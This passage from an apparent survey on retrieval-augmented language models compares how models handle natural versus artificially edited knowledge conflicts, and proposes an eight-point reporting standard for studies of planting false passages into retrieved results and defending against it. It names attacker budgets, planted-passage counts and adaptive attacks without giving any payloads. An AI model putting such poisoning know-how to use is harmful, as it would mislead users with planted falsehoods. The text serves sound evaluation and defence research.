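The two columns cover different questions, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the questions are. Entity substitution avoids this problem because researchers can test the same question before and after the edit. When Liu and colleagues altered half of the results for questions from Natural Questions, the score of a Phi-3 model trained on QACC fell from 34.2 to 29.7.

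Natural conflicts are harder to label than artificial edits, where the researchers know exactly what changed. In QACC, one annotator labeled each question. A researcher who checked 50 examples agreed with the annotators on the correct answer 88% of the time. Agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A method developed for artificial conflicts can fail on natural ones. Liu and colleagues trained Phi-3 to find "perturbed" passages and ignore them, following the approach of Hong and colleagues. On natural conflicts, this lowered its score from 44.4 to 38.2. Training it to explain its answers, using the annotators' explanations, raised the score to 47.3 and also helped with artificial edits. Keeping only results from trusted websites slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 on conflicting questions, from 59.3 to 57.5.

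These models date from 2024, but the newer ones that Han and colleagues tested on health questions also became less accurate when a second web page contradicted the correct one.

### A minimal reporting standard

Xu and colleagues warn that results from different papers are hard to compare because the attackers have different access, budgets and goals. A study can make comparison possible by reporting at least the following:

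1. **The expected response.** The study should specify whether the reader must follow the passage, keep the true answer or report a conflict, and the date for which the accepted answers hold.
2. **All outcomes before and after the attack.** A table like the invented one above is enough, with a separate column for refusals. It should cover every question, including those the system first answered wrongly.
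3. **The effect of any defence with and without an attack.** This includes failures that the defence introduces, genuine passages that it removes and the extra computing time.
4. **The matching rule.** The alias lists should cover the correct answer as well as the attacker's, and people should check a sample of the judgements.
5. **The route to the reader.** The study should give k, the number of planted passages, their positions and how many correct passages remain, and should specify whether the false text had to pass through the retriever.
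6. **The attacker's knowledge and tools.** A study of a defence should include at least one attack adapted to it, and should name the model that wrote the false text.
7. **The uncertainty.** With 100 questions, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging three runs, as *GuardRAG* does, does not reduce the part of this error that comes from the choice of questions.
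8. **A result on natural conflicts.** Without one, a defence may only have learned to recognise the marks that artificial edits leave.
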